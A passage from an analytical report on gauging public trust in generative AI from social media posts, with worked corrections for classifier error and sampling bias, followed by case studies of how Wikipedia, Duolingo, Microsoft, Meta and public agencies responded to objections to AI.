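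The Drexel team's kappa was 0.42, which researchers usually call moderate. The paper also reports an average agreement rate of 77 percent, which is the average share of annotators who sided with the majority. That share can be higher than the share of pairs of annotators who agree. When three people choose "trust" and two choose "distrust", 60 percent side with the majority, but only four of the ten possible pairs agree. Three of the five annotators agreed on 39 percent of the retained posts, four on 36 percent and all five on 25 percent, so about 60 percent of pairs agreed. Chance would have produced roughly 31 percent.

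Many posts are ambiguous or ironic, so even careful annotators may agree only moderately. This limits how much anyone can say about a program's accuracy, because the only standard to check it against is the annotators' majority vote, often three to two. By discarding posts without a majority, the team probably also removed many of the hardest cases from the test. The program still had to label posts like these in the full collection, so its real accuracy is likely to be somewhat lower than its score.

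### Teaching a program to label the rest

A classifier is a program that assigns labels. Researchers can train one on labelled examples or prompt a large language model, which means giving it written instructions. The Drexel team trained five smaller models on 1,558 labelled posts, prompted a range of larger ones, and compared them all on 446 posts it had set aside.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did best, using definitions of the labels but no examples. Its F1 score was 0.80, compared with 0.77 for the best trained model. F1 combines precision (what share of the posts given a label fit it) with recall (what share of the posts that fit a label were given it). The team then used GPT-5.1 to label the whole collection.

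| Label | Precision | Recall | Share of all posts (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | 0.88 | 0.80 | 31 |
| Distrust | 0.86 | 0.91 | 26 |
| Neither | 0.55 | 0.65 | 41 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1 |

GPT-5.1 mistook trust for distrust, or the reverse, in only 9 of the 446 test posts. It was much worse at recognising posts that expressed neither, and it missed 85 percent of those that expressed both. The 1 percent figure for mixed feelings is therefore very unreliable. Mixed feelings were far more common in the 47-country survey.

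The last step is to track the labels over time. Trust made up about 30 to 35 percent of posts in most months and distrust 20 to 30 percent. Trust rose in mid-2023, after the release of GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, while distrust spiked in late 2023 around OpenAI's developer conference. OpenAI's board also fired and rehired its chief executive that November, so monthly counts cannot separate the effects of the two events.

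### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Researchers who know how often a classifier errs can correct its count. Let *s* be its sensitivity, the share of trust posts that it labels as trust (the same thing as recall). Let *c* be its specificity, the share of all other posts that it correctly leaves out. If the true share of trust posts is *p*, the classifier finds a share *s* × *p* correctly and adds (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*) by mistake. The measured share, *q*, is the sum of the two. Solving for *p* gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

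p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Suppose a classifier labels 45 percent of posts as trust, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The true share, *p*, is then (0.45 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1), or 0.50. The classifier missed a fifth of the real trust posts and wrongly labeled a tenth of the others as trust, so its estimate was 5 percentage points too low.

Correcting for a language model's errors can change an estimate substantially. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) describes a model that flagged signs of mental ill health in 29.4 percent of 2,977 British police incident logs. The estimate fell to 22.9 percent after the researchers adjusted for errors that human reviewers had found.

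Classifier errors distort trends less than levels. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a drug discovery paper that uses the same formula, shows that a classifier with constant error rates shrinks the measured difference between two groups to *s* + *c* − 1 times its true size. With the figures above, a real rise of 10 points would appear as a rise of 7. The direction is right if the error rates stay the same, but that is a risky assumption over three years in which people's slang and jokes about AI have changed along with the products.

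Rare complaints are much harder to count. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) describes a case in which one post in a thousand belongs to a category and the classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. About half of the flagged posts are false alarms. A hospital searching for reports that a chatbot gave dangerous advice would have to read the posts its classifier flagged.

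The same paper warns that the correction fails if researchers check the classifier on posts chosen differently from the rest, as happened in the Drexel study. To get enough useful examples, the team had two other language models pick out likely posts, aiming for a sample with 40 percent trust, 40 percent distrust and 20 percent neither. With the error rates from the test posts, the formula puts trust at about 32 percent, almost the same as the measured 31 percent. But GPT-5.1 wrongly labelled 16 of the roughly 74 "neither" test posts as trust and 11 as distrust, and these errors must be far more common in the full collection because it has a much larger share of "neither" posts.

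Applying the error rates to each label separately gives about 23 percent trust, 18 percent distrust and nearly 60 percent neither. These figures are rough because they depend heavily on 27 misread posts. Trust is still slightly more common than distrust, but most of the posts probably express no view on trust, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of polarised opinion.

### Reasons for trust, and who expresses it

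Personal experience with AI was the main reason in most posts that expressed trust, distrust or both. General impressions of the technology came up more often in trust posts, and opinions of the companies more often in distrust posts. News reports, friends and family mattered little. This is to be expected on boards for people who use the products. People who refuse to use chatbots have little reason to join r/ChatGPT, and may well distrust them for other reasons.

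The team also examined what people trusted or distrusted about AI. Its classifiers tagged 95 percent of the posts expressing trust with competence. They tagged 88 percent of those expressing distrust with unreliability, and only 16 percent with malevolence, the belief that AI has harmful intentions. Pessianzadeh and colleagues conclude that users care more about whether AI works than whether it is good. That may be true, but the classifiers recognised ethical judgments poorly. On human-labelled posts, the best models had F1 scores of about 0.9 for competence and no more than 0.35 for transparency or integrity. The human annotators also used those two labels less consistently. Complaints about how a company behaves can take many forms, which makes them harder to recognise than complaints about wrong answers.

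Business leaders, academics, software developers and technology professionals expressed more trust than distrust, while AI ethicists and the general public expressed more distrust. Educators and people classed simply as AI users, the largest group, were about evenly divided.

GPT-5.1 inferred from the posts which group each writer belonged to, such as AI users, ethicists or the general public, with an F1 score of 0.80. Some of these groups overlap. A member of the general public who posts on r/ChatGPT is usually also an AI user, and anyone who writes about the harm AI does to society sounds like an ethicist, whatever their job. Some of the difference in trust between the groups may therefore come from the labelling, because a distrustful post can make its writer look like an ethicist.

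### Why other studies find a different balance

Another study of Reddit found nearly the opposite. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 posts from 20 subreddits between October 2022 and December 2025. Among posts that mentioned a single AI model, 38 percent were negative, 20 percent positive and 42 percent neutral.

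They measured sentiment, meaning whether a post is favourable or unfavourable, rather than trust. A person can be furious with ChatGPT and still rely on it. This explains only part of the gap, because the Drexel annotators also counted complaints about bad performance as distrust. The dates probably matter too. Negative posts about OpenAI rose from 27 percent in late 2022 to 46 percent in late 2025, but the Drexel data stop in June 2025, before OpenAI replaced its default model with GPT-5 and many users objected. Running both classifiers on the same posts would show how much of the gap comes from the definitions.

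Opinion of Anthropic, which makes Claude, moved the other way. Between late 2023 and late 2025, the share of posts about it that were positive rose from about 20 to 35 percent, and the negative share fell from 49 to 27 percent. A single trend line for "trust in generative AI" hides such differences and mostly reflects opinion of OpenAI, which appeared in about 70 percent of the posts that named a model or company.

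A change in what people post about can also look like a change in how they feel about AI. Lai and colleagues, who developed the Chinese trust scale, studied 595,403 posts published on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, between January 2023 and 1 September 2024. They trained a classifier to find posts about AI's effects on society, then used a DeepSeek language model to label each post's topic and stance. The model's stance labels matched human judgments on 80 percent of a 200-post sample, with a kappa of 0.72.

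Stance depended on the topic. Posts about misinformation and deepfakes were 83 percent negative, while those about work, education and regulation were mostly neutral. Over the period, the share of posts about work fell by 8.3 percentage points, while the share about education rose by 6.6 points and the share about emotional interaction with AI rose by 4.0. In late August 2024, posts about deepfakes suddenly made up much of the discussion.

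Lai and colleagues therefore estimated how stance would have changed if the search terms and the mix of topics had stayed the same. In that estimate, negative posts rose by 0.3 points and positive posts by 1.5, and both changes were small enough to be chance. The topics people discussed on Weibo had changed, but their opinions on each topic had stayed much the same. An institution should want to see both the raw and the adjusted figures, because a week of angry posts about deepfakes puts pressure on anyone launching a voice-cloning service, even if opinion on deepfakes has not changed in a year.

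The choice of platform also matters. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, compared how five channels discussed health uses of language models from December 2022 to December 2024. They started with 62,783 items that contained both a health term and an AI term, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones, such as complaints about people "abusing" ChatGPT to write essays, which left 21,773. They measured tone with software that scores a text by its emotional words.

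YouTube and TikTok were the most positive of the five sources, and news articles were close to neutral. Tone became more positive over the two years. But 79 percent of news articles mentioned risks to the quality of information, such as invented facts, whereas TikTok videos and Reddit posts mentioned risks much less often. Only 3 percent of the TikTok videos and 6 percent of the Reddit posts mentioned risks to the human side of care. They also focused more than the other sources on therapy and emotional companionship, where a mistake can do serious harm.

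TikTok videos about medical chatbots are mostly enthusiastic and mention few dangers, but a hospital would be wrong to read this as trust. People making a short video about a recipe or exercise plan have no particular reason to list risks, and some are selling something. Their enthusiasm is also weak evidence that patients would let a language model write to them about a biopsy.

### Who writes the posts

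Even a perfect classifier would measure only the opinions of people who post. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 people in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, or around one in every 10,000 ChatGPT users. They note that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated.

A hypothetical example shows how much uneven posting can distort measures of public trust. Suppose AI enthusiasts are 20 percent of the public but write 80 percent of the posts about AI. Suppose also that 70 percent of enthusiasts trust AI and say so when they post, compared with 30 percent of everyone else.

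- Among posts, the share expressing trust is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62 percent.
- Among the public, the share who trust AI is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 30 = 38 percent.

Most posts express trust, although most people do not trust AI. Correcting for classifier error does not remove this bias. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 would label 53 percent of posts as trusting, and the formula would correct that to 62 percent, still 24 points above the share of the public that trusts AI. Collecting more posts would reduce the margin of error but not the bias. The bias can also run the other way, if contented users have nothing to write about and so post less than disappointed ones.

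*Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, 2023), an early study, took more care than many later ones to limit the influence of bots and prolific posters. Miyazaki and colleagues collected about 5.1 million English tweets from January 2019 to March 2023. They checked frequent posters with a bot-detection program and removed 13,315 suspected bots, which had written 872,893 of the tweets. Further cleaning left about 3.1 million tweets by 1.1 million people. They averaged each person's tweets before averaging across people, so someone who tweeted 500 times counted no more than someone who tweeted once.

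Averaging by person reduces the influence of heavy posters but doesn't account for people who stay silent. If enthusiasts in the invented example made up half of the accounts that post, averaging by person would give 50 percent, which is closer to the public's 38 percent but still 12 points too high. To close the rest of the gap, researchers would need a survey that shows how many people of each kind there are in the population and how each kind feels, including those who never post.

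Miyazaki and colleagues also identified 30 occupations from people's Twitter profiles and compared each group's tweets about AI with its tweets in general. Most occupations were more positive about AI than about other subjects. Lawyers usually tweeted in a fairly negative tone but were unusually positive about AI. Illustrators were the most negative by a wide margin, mainly because companies had trained image generators on artists' work without asking.

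Occupations whose work overlapped more with AI's abilities tended to be more positive, with a correlation of 0.71 on one measure of exposure. Excluding illustrators lowered the correlation to 0.47, which could be due to chance with so few occupations, and a different measure of exposure showed no clear relationship. The tweets also cover a brief early period, when invented facts, now among the most familiar complaints about chatbots, hardly appeared as a topic.

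### What an institution can learn from posts

Posts are most useful for quickly finding out what is bothering people. Dai and colleagues found that posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT began to increase soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. They designed a monitoring method that uses only the data available up to each date, and found that it could have detected the increase by October 2024. OpenAI did not publicly acknowledge the problem until months later. A yearly survey would probably have missed it, because few pollsters would have thought to ask about it. An institution using such a monitor would also need to know how often it raises false alarms.

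The number of posts about a problem is a poor guide to its size. A usage study from OpenAI, which Dai and colleagues cite, found that only 1.9 percent of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social or emotional issues. Researchers could not have estimated that share from posts on r/ChatGPT, though a rare use can still be a serious one.

Falling numbers are just as ambiguous. Posts about programming became less common on the board, and Dai and colleagues suggest that using ChatGPT to write code had become too ordinary to mention, or that programmers had moved to specialised boards. In January 2023, 61 percent of requests for help were about how to use ChatGPT, but by November 2025 only 26 percent were. Over the same period, the share of requests about it not working as expected rose from 17 to 32 percent. More such complaints may mean that people have come to depend on the tool.

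Researchers can also use posts to see who is complaining if they study communities separately. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) summarises earlier research on Reddit in which teachers worried about students using AI and distrusted the software meant to detect it, while students worried about false accusations. A university that read only the teachers' boards might buy better detection software and make the students' problem worse. Similarly, illustrators' anger about training data would barely affect an average across all of Twitter, but a publisher choosing cover art needs to know about it.

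Measures of trust expressed online don't show how many of the people an institution serves would accept its plans. Patients, benefit claimants and parents may never post about the tool it is considering. Trust is more common than distrust in the Drexel posts, but Pew's surveys of American adults find far more people concerned than excited about AI. Both findings can be true because they measure different things in different populations.

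An institution has reason to read online posts even when they do not represent the public, because a small group can still create problems for it. Some companies have reversed decisions after online protests. If a hospital sees a new complaint spreading online, it can read a few hundred of the posts to understand the problem, then ask a random sample of its patients whether they have the same complaint.

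## How companies respond to objections

Angry posts harm a company only when customers cancel, volunteers stop working, employees stall or business clients delay signing contracts. The likelihood of this varies widely between companies, so the same anger can end one AI project and barely affect another. In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, paused a small trial of AI summaries after its volunteers objected. The same year, the language-learning company Duolingo kept its AI plan after customers threatened a boycott.

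### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, the people who deal with it can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Deleting the Duolingo app is exit, and writing an angry comment under the company's latest video is voice. Some users do both, and others say they are leaving but stay.

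When customers leave, exit reduces revenue directly, but the company learns very little about why they left. A company that loses a thousand subscribers in a week knows that something is wrong, but the cause could be the price, a rival or the new chatbot. Customers who use voice, by complaining, give their reasons, but a company can ignore them unless its managers believe that exit, bad publicity or a regulator's attention will follow.

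Hirschman expected people to complain less when they could leave easily. Someone who can switch photo apps in a minute has little reason to argue with the makers of the old one. Loyal people tend to stay with an organisation and try to repair it. The loudest critics of an AI feature may therefore be the people who care most about the product, or those who would find it hardest to replace.

Albert Hirschman gave the example of a declining state school. The parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people best able to explain what has gone wrong. Something similar could happen to a website for illustrators that starts accepting AI-generated pictures. If the artists who object most leave quietly, complaints will fall while the site gets worse, and a manager who tracks online sentiment may conclude that everyone has calmed down.

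Some people can neither leave a company nor object to its use of AI. For example, an insurance customer may be bound by a one-year contract and not know that a chatbot now handles claims.

### An illustrative decision rule

Suppose a company cares only about its own money. It would then launch an AI feature if

benefit > chance of backlash × cost of backlash

As a simplified illustration, suppose a company releases a feature only if it would earn more than the expected cost of a backlash. Real companies rarely decide so neatly. If the feature would earn $5 million and a backlash would cost $30 million, a 10 percent chance of a backlash has an expected cost of $3 million, so the company should expect to gain $2 million. At 20 percent, the expected cost is $6 million, and the company should expect to lose $1 million. The break-even point is one in six, or about 17 percent. A company can therefore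 have good reason to drop a feature that probably wouldn't have caused a backlash.

Few managers could say whether the chance of a backlash is 10 or 20 percent. A fairly small group of critics might change a company's decision to deploy generative AI just by making a manager less confident, even if most customers don't object.

The calculation changes if the company can withdraw the feature quickly. Suppose that after a backlash it would forgo the $5 million gain and lose only $2 million in wasted work and embarrassment. If the chance of backlash is 20 percent, the company has an 80 percent chance of gaining $5 million and a 20 percent chance of losing $2 million, which is worth $3.6 million on average. Launching would still pay at any chance of backlash below 71 percent. Companies that can withdraw features cheaply therefore have reason to try ones they expect many people to dislike, and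 they will have planned for some of the withdrawals.

A company can also change the feature before launch, for example by making it "opt-in", so that it stays off until a user turns it on. Suppose this cuts the benefit to $3 million but lowers the chance of backlash from 20 to 5 percent. The expected cost of backlash falls to $1.5 million, and the company now expects to gain $1.5 million instead of losing $1 million.

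By this rule, the uses most vulnerable to objections are visible, earn the company little, and either depend on people who can leave or involve people who never agreed to take part. One example is a public tool that makes pictures of strangers from their photographs. A program that sorts a firm's invoices is much safer because hardly anyone outside the firm will know it exists. Customer-service chatbots fall in between, since customers notice them but may be bound to the company by a contract.

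The rule counts a harm only if somebody can make the company suffer for it. It would allow a chatbot that misleads customers without their finding out, and it could block a harmless feature because it annoys influential people. A company that follows the rule may avoid backlash without having a social license.

### Wikipedia's editors stop a trial

In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation planned to show some readers AI-written summaries at the top of Wikipedia articles. The summaries came from Aya, a Cohere model that anyone can download. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Wikipedia cancels plan to test AI summaries after editors skewer the idea*, the foundation said the two-week, opt-in experiment was meant to make complex articles easier for people with different reading levels. It also wanted to gauge interest in the feature and work out how volunteers could moderate it.

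Wikipedia's volunteer editors strongly opposed the AI-generated summaries. Their replies on a discussion page included "Absolutely not" and "strongest possible oppose", according to Neowin's *Wikipedia suffers backlash from human editors over AI summaries, prompting feature pause*. One editor, quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash*, predicted "immediate and irreversible harm" to readers and to the site's reputation as a serious source. Another argued that Google's use of AI summaries was no reason for Wikipedia to have them.

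They also objected to the foundation's process. The foundation said the idea had been "discussed", but one editor replied that the discussion it linked to had a single participant, who worked for the foundation. *“Yuck”: Wikipedia pauses AI summaries after editor revolt* (Whitwam, 2025) reports that foundation representatives had talked with editors about AI at a conference in 2024. A manager later conceded that the foundation had introduced the idea badly. In Thomson and Boutilier's pyramid, the mining consultants' model of a social license, the failure would fall at the first boundary, legitimacy, because the other editors did not recognise a conversation with conference attendees as a way of reaching a decision.

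The Wikimedia Foundation paused the project. It was in an unusually weak position because Wikipedia depends on unpaid editors, and the foundation could not hire replacements if many of them left. Editors therefore had leverage without having to threaten to leave. The foundation also had little to lose by stopping, since it was only testing interest in a feature.

The episode is poor evidence of what readers wanted. Editors objected on readers' behalf, and the pause ended an experiment that might have shown whether readers agreed. The editors may still have been right, because readers who like a summary may not be able to tell that it misstates the article below it.

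### Duolingo carries on through a boycott

In April 2025, Duolingo's chief executive, Luis von Ahn, announced in a memo on LinkedIn that the company would be "AI-first". Duolingo would stop using contractors for work that AI could do, and would let a team hire only if it could not automate more of its work. He wrote that the company would rather accept "occasional small hits on quality" than move slowly. Customer Experience Dive (2025) reported that customers responded by saying on social media that they would boycott the app.

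Worldwide, 41.1 percent of the online conversation about Duolingo's announcement was negative and 24.5 percent was positive, according to figures from the media-monitoring firm CARMA reported by Marketing-Interactive. In Asia the shares were almost equal, at 26.5 percent negative and 26.1 percent positive. Before the announcement, people often used words such as "love" and "helpful" about Duolingo; afterwards "delete" and "quitting" became prominent. The company, which was known for its jokey videos, briefly removed everything from its TikTok account.

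Von Ahn changed his explanation of the plan more than the plan itself. He told the *New York Times* that he "did not give enough context", and that Duolingo had never laid off full-time employees and did not plan to. Fortune (2025) reported that the number of contractors would still rise and fall with the company's needs, while salaried staff would get more done with AI. His reassurance about layoffs therefore did not cover the contractors, whose work the memo had singled out.

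In the quarter of the protest, Duolingo had 40 percent more daily users than a year earlier. That was at the low end of the company's forecast, and von Ahn blamed the protest. PR Daily quotes him telling investors that growth was lower "because I said some stuff about AI". He had cancellation figures that outsiders could not see, but he also had a motive to blame the protest, since investors worry less about a bad month on social media than about a product that is losing its appeal.

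Growth in daily users slowed to 36 percent in the third quarter of 2025, when Duolingo (2025) reported more than 50 million daily users and 41 percent revenue growth. By the first quarter of 2026, user growth had slowed to 21 percent and revenue growth to 27 percent, according to LongYield (2026) in *Duolingo*, an investment newsletter. User growth then recovered to 23 percent in the second quarter and 29 percent in the third, according to Sanders (2026) in *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, but revenue growth kept falling, to 13.7 percent.

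The timing of the slowdown does not fit a boycott well. People who deleted the app in anger would mostly have done so in the first weeks, but growth was lowest almost a year later. Another explanation for the fall in revenue growth is that the company chose to attract more users at the expense of short-term revenue, aiming for 100 million daily users by 2028 (The Next Web, 2026). This does not explain why user growth had slowed before that decision, though growth of 40 percent a year is harder to sustain as an app gets bigger.

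A fast-growing company can lose many users over AI and see only a slight dip in growth, so Duolingo's growth figures could also conceal a sizeable boycott. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026) reports 64.9 million daily users after a year of 29 percent growth, which implies about 50 million in the third quarter of 2025 and 37 million a year earlier. Each percentage point of growth in that 2025 quarter was therefore about 370,000 people. If the protest had driven away 1.8 million daily users, it would have reduced growth to 36 percent from a possible 41, and the company would still have reported a record.

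Duolingo could measure the protest's effect by comparing cancellations in the weeks before and after the memo, both in countries where the story spread widely and in countries where it barely appeared. If cancellations rose only in the first group, the protest would be the most likely cause.

### Microsoft and Meta change the terms

Microsoft has twice backed down over AI in Windows, but kept the technology both times. The first case involved Recall, announced on 20 May 2024. Recall takes periodic screenshots that the user can search later. It retrieves old material rather than generating anything new, so it is not a typical generative AI tool, but Microsoft marketed it as one of the main reasons to buy a Copilot+ PC, a new kind of AI computer.

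Microsoft's Recall feature for Windows keeps a searchable record of everything someone has done on a computer, which would be very useful to a thief. Cybersecurity researchers criticised the feature and British regulators began to look into it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft makes Windows' Recall feature opt-in following cybersecurity concerns* (2024). In response, Microsoft left Recall off unless the owner turned it on, encrypted the search index, and required users to prove their identity before looking at the stored pictures, according to its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024). On 13 June, five days before the planned release, Microsoft restricted Recall to volunteers who test early versions of Windows, but said it still intended to offer the feature on all Copilot+ PCs.

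Microsoft had not released Recall, so customers could not stop using it in protest. The pressure came from a regulator and from technical experts who described a specific danger. Ordinary users' anger may have added to the pressure, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the experts and the regulator.

Microsoft's second retreat involved Copilot, the AI assistant it had put into many parts of Windows 11. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Reduces Copilot Integrations in Windows 11* (2026) describes months of complaints from users about faulty updates and unwanted AI features, and a sense that Microsoft cared more about Copilot than about Windows. In March 2026 Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, promised to remove "unnecessary Copilot entry points", starting with the screenshot tool, Photos, Widgets and Notepad. His letter, *Our commitment to Windows quality* (2026), also promised a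 movable taskbar and fewer interruptions from updates, so AI was one of several complaints it addressed.

Hirschman's argument fits this case well. Someone who dislikes a button in Notepad is unlikely to learn a new operating system to avoid it, so users stayed and complained. In July, Microsoft's *Windows quality* (2026) reported that the company had begun simplifying AI in the apps that come with Windows, and that many of its improvements would reach ordinary users from the autumn. Microsoft gave no usage figures in either letter. It may have removed the buttons because people resented them, or because hardly anyone clicked them.

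Meta, which owns Instagram, backed down much faster. On 7 July 2026 it released Muse Image, an image generator that let people tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person's likeness into a new image. Meta included public accounts by default, so their owners had to opt out. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) linked the dispute to a wider argument about whether companies should get people's agreement before using their faces.

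Instagram users shared instructions for opting out. Veiga (2026) reported in *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members to change their settings. Creative Artists Agency, which represents film stars, complained to Meta on behalf of its clients. The agency called the feature irresponsible (Quartz, 2026). On 10 July, Meta added a note to its original announcement, *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), saying that the feature had "missed the mark" and was no longer available.

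Most of the people at risk did not use the tool, but it could draw on their photographs. People in that position normally have little influence over a product. Some of these people, however, were famous, had agents and a union, and attracted large audiences to Instagram. A similar feature that used pictures of people in a poor neighbourhood might have lasted longer.

Meta gave up very little. It kept Muse Image in its apps and went ahead with plans to bring it to Facebook, Messenger and advertisers. In September it launched a personal AI agent, which carries out longer tasks for its user. *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (Axios, 2026) describes the agent as a key next step for Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. PPC Land (2026) points out that Meta did not disclose how many pictures people made with the withdrawn feature or how many accounts they used. Without those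 numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the feature was popular enough for Meta to miss.

In each of these cases, the company responded to protest by changing who had to agree or where the AI appeared, but kept the larger product. These changes still mattered to the people affected, since a screen recorder that is off by default exposes far fewer people than one that is on. But withdrawing a feature concedes little to people who object to the whole technology or to the company behind it.

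### Employees and business clients

Employees have good reasons to keep their objections to themselves. Quitting is expensive, and a manager may take a complaint as disloyalty. Researchers who apply Hirschman's ideas to workplaces have therefore added another response, neglect, in which people stay and say nothing but put in less effort. An employee can open the new AI tool once, decide it is a threat or a nuisance, and go back to the old way of working.

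Employees can also stop using an employer's AI tool without quitting their jobs. In the 47-country survey by Gillespie and colleagues, most employees who used AI at work preferred free public tools to the ones their employer provided. Convenience may be the only reason. Still, an employer can't infer from low use of its assistant that staff dislike AI, or from a lack of complaints that they like the assistant.

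Business writers often argue that distrust among staff harms companies. In *Trust Is the Missing Ingredient in the AI Revolution*, Leibner (2026), a consultant who advises large companies on such problems, says distrustful employees withhold information and managers defend their territories, which slows decisions. His column offers no measurements. *The Trust Tax Is AI's Hidden Cost* (TradeIdea, 2026) argues, also without data, that workers who expect AI to replace them will use it little and oppose it inside the company, and that checking every output can cancel out the labour savings that justified the purchase.

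Checking can use up most of the time an AI tool saves. Suppose a clerk takes 20 minutes to write a letter and an AI tool drafts it in one. The tool saves 15 minutes if the clerk spends four minutes reading the draft, but only two if the clerk distrusts it and spends 17 minutes checking every sentence. That distrust may be reasonable, because a tool that regularly invents facts needs that much checking, and the extra time is wasted only when the checks find nothing that matters.

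Employers could test how much of the resistance to a new tool comes from fear of losing jobs. A company could pick some teams at random and guarantee in writing that it will not cut their jobs because of time the tool saves. If those teams then used the tool much more than the others, fear of replacement had been holding people back. If not, the company should look for faults in the tool.

Business clients object differently, by delaying. TradeIdea describes how procurement staff, lawyers and compliance departments may each ask where a tool's training data came from, who can read what employees type into it, and who pays if it fails. They may also demand human review and the right to cancel. If a tool would save a client $5 million a year, a six-month review costs the client $2.5 million in savings. The seller also has to pay staff to answer the questions, so small customers may not be worth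 pursuing.

Public distrust is not the only reason companies review AI tools. Large companies review most important software, and some reviews keep out tools that would have done damage. The American outdoor retailer REI had no chance to review an AI image tool that altered one of its advertisements in June 2026. PPC Land reports that Meta had enrolled REI's advertising account in the tool without the retailer's knowledge. The tool visibly deformed a bicycle in a supplier's photograph, and the advertisement ran on Instagram for about a week before REI's marketing team noticed and had it removed.

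Even so, more than 8 million advertisers were using at least one of Meta's AI tools for making advertisements by the end of March 2026, twice as many as about four months earlier. Most of the growth came from small and medium-sized businesses, which rarely have a compliance department that could delay adoption. But if Meta enrolled other advertisers the way it enrolled REI, some of the 8 million never decided to use AI, and the total overstates advertisers' approval.

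### What a list of reversals leaves out

Withdrawn AI features make good news stories. In August 2026, *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) listed several, including an AI feature in Google Earth that lasted a day and Meta's Instagram tool. The list includes only features that companies withdrew, so it can't show whether companies usually give in to objections.

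Invented numbers make the problem clearer. Suppose companies launch 1,000 AI features in a year, and 100 of them cause a loud protest.

| | Withdrawn | Kept | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loud protest | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| No loud protest | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Companies withdrew 20 of the 100 features that drew protests. A journalist who looks only at those 20 will miss the 80 protests that failed. Companies also withdrew 5 percent of the features that nobody protested about, perhaps because those features were expensive or hardly anyone used them. At that rate, about five of the 100 would have been withdrawn anyway, so the protests may have ended 15. Even 15 could be too many, because bad features are likely both to anger people and to fail for other reasons.

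The cases in this section are also skewed toward well-documented conflicts, which are easier to study than launches that nobody noticed. They show that companies sometimes give way to objections and sometimes proceed despite them, but not how often they do either.

Lists of reversals also miss the features that companies abandon before launch. A manager who watched Meta withdraw a feature in three days may drop a similar plan without anyone outside the company hearing about it. If companies abandoned another 50 features in the example before launch because they feared a protest, public distrust would have stopped more than three times as many features as the 15 in the table. Internal documents and interviews with product managers would be better evidence of these decisions than news reports.

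Researchers could test whether online anger predicts what companies do with AI by taking a complete list of launches from release notes, before anyone knows how each one will turn out. For each launch, they would measure the share of negative posts in the first week, then check after six months whether the company had kept, changed or withdrawn the feature. Duolingo would count as a case in which negative posts outnumbered positive ones but the plan changed little. The researchers would also need to correct for errors in their sentiment classifier and for the small number of people who write most of the posts.

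Even if public anger predicts which features companies withdraw, it may not cause the withdrawals, because a faulty product can lead to both. Researchers could test this by comparing similar features launched on quiet news days with those launched just before a major, unrelated news story, which would draw attention away from any protest without improving the feature. If companies withdrew fewer of the features launched before major news, that would be good evidence that public anger itself changes their decisions.

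## How public bodies respond to objections

A person who dislikes Duolingo's use of AI can delete the app, but someone who objects to a benefits agency's use of AI still needs the benefit. Andrews (2022) points out in *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* that people cannot choose to have nothing to do with government. They can also rarely choose which government they deal with. In Hirschman's terms, exit (leaving) is mostly unavailable, which leaves only voice (complaining). An agency also loses no revenue when people complain.

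To have an effect, complaints have to reach someone who can hurt the agency or its minister. A newspaper can embarrass a minister before an election, a court can rule a decision unlawful, a doctors' association can tell its members not to cooperate, and a procurement office can refuse to pay a supplier. Andrews adds parliaments and auditors-general to this list, and argues that government needs stricter controls than business because government can fine people, imprison them and take away their children.

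Objections can take years to change what a public body does. Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple automated arithmetic, not generative AI, to claim that welfare recipients owed the state money. Recipients and journalists were protesting loudly by early 2017, but the government kept the scheme's central method until a court challenge in November 2019. It later agreed to refund or cancel 470,000 wrongly raised debts and to pay compensation, in a settlement that Andrews puts at about A$1.2 billion.

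Officials rarely gain much personally when a tool saves money, but a scandal can end their careers, so they have reason to avoid anything that might make the news. But they can also ignore a great deal of quiet dissatisfaction, because the people who use public services can't go elsewhere.

### Earlier disputes over algorithms

Three well-known disputes over public algorithms predate ChatGPT and did not involve generative AI. In Toronto, a sister company of Google proposed in 2017 to fill part of the waterfront with sensors and use the data to manage energy, parking and waste. Residents, academics and activists objected to the surveillance for three years. The company dropped the plan in May 2020 and blamed the economic uncertainty of the pandemic, so the opposition may have contributed without being decisive.

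After school exams in England were cancelled in 2020, the exams regulator used a statistical formula to set grades, which lowered about two in five of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. Ministers went back to the teachers' grades four days after the results came out in August. In the Netherlands, a biased algorithm helped the tax authority pick out parents to investigate over childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The scandal took years to surface, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

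The difference in speed probably has a lot to do with how the victims found out. The English students all got their grades on the same morning, compared them, and could point to a ready alternative. Each Dutch family dealt with the tax office alone, and people easily disbelieve a family accused of fraud. A chatbot that gives each claimant slightly wrong advice in private would resemble the Dutch case more than the English one.

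### The NHS care.data programme

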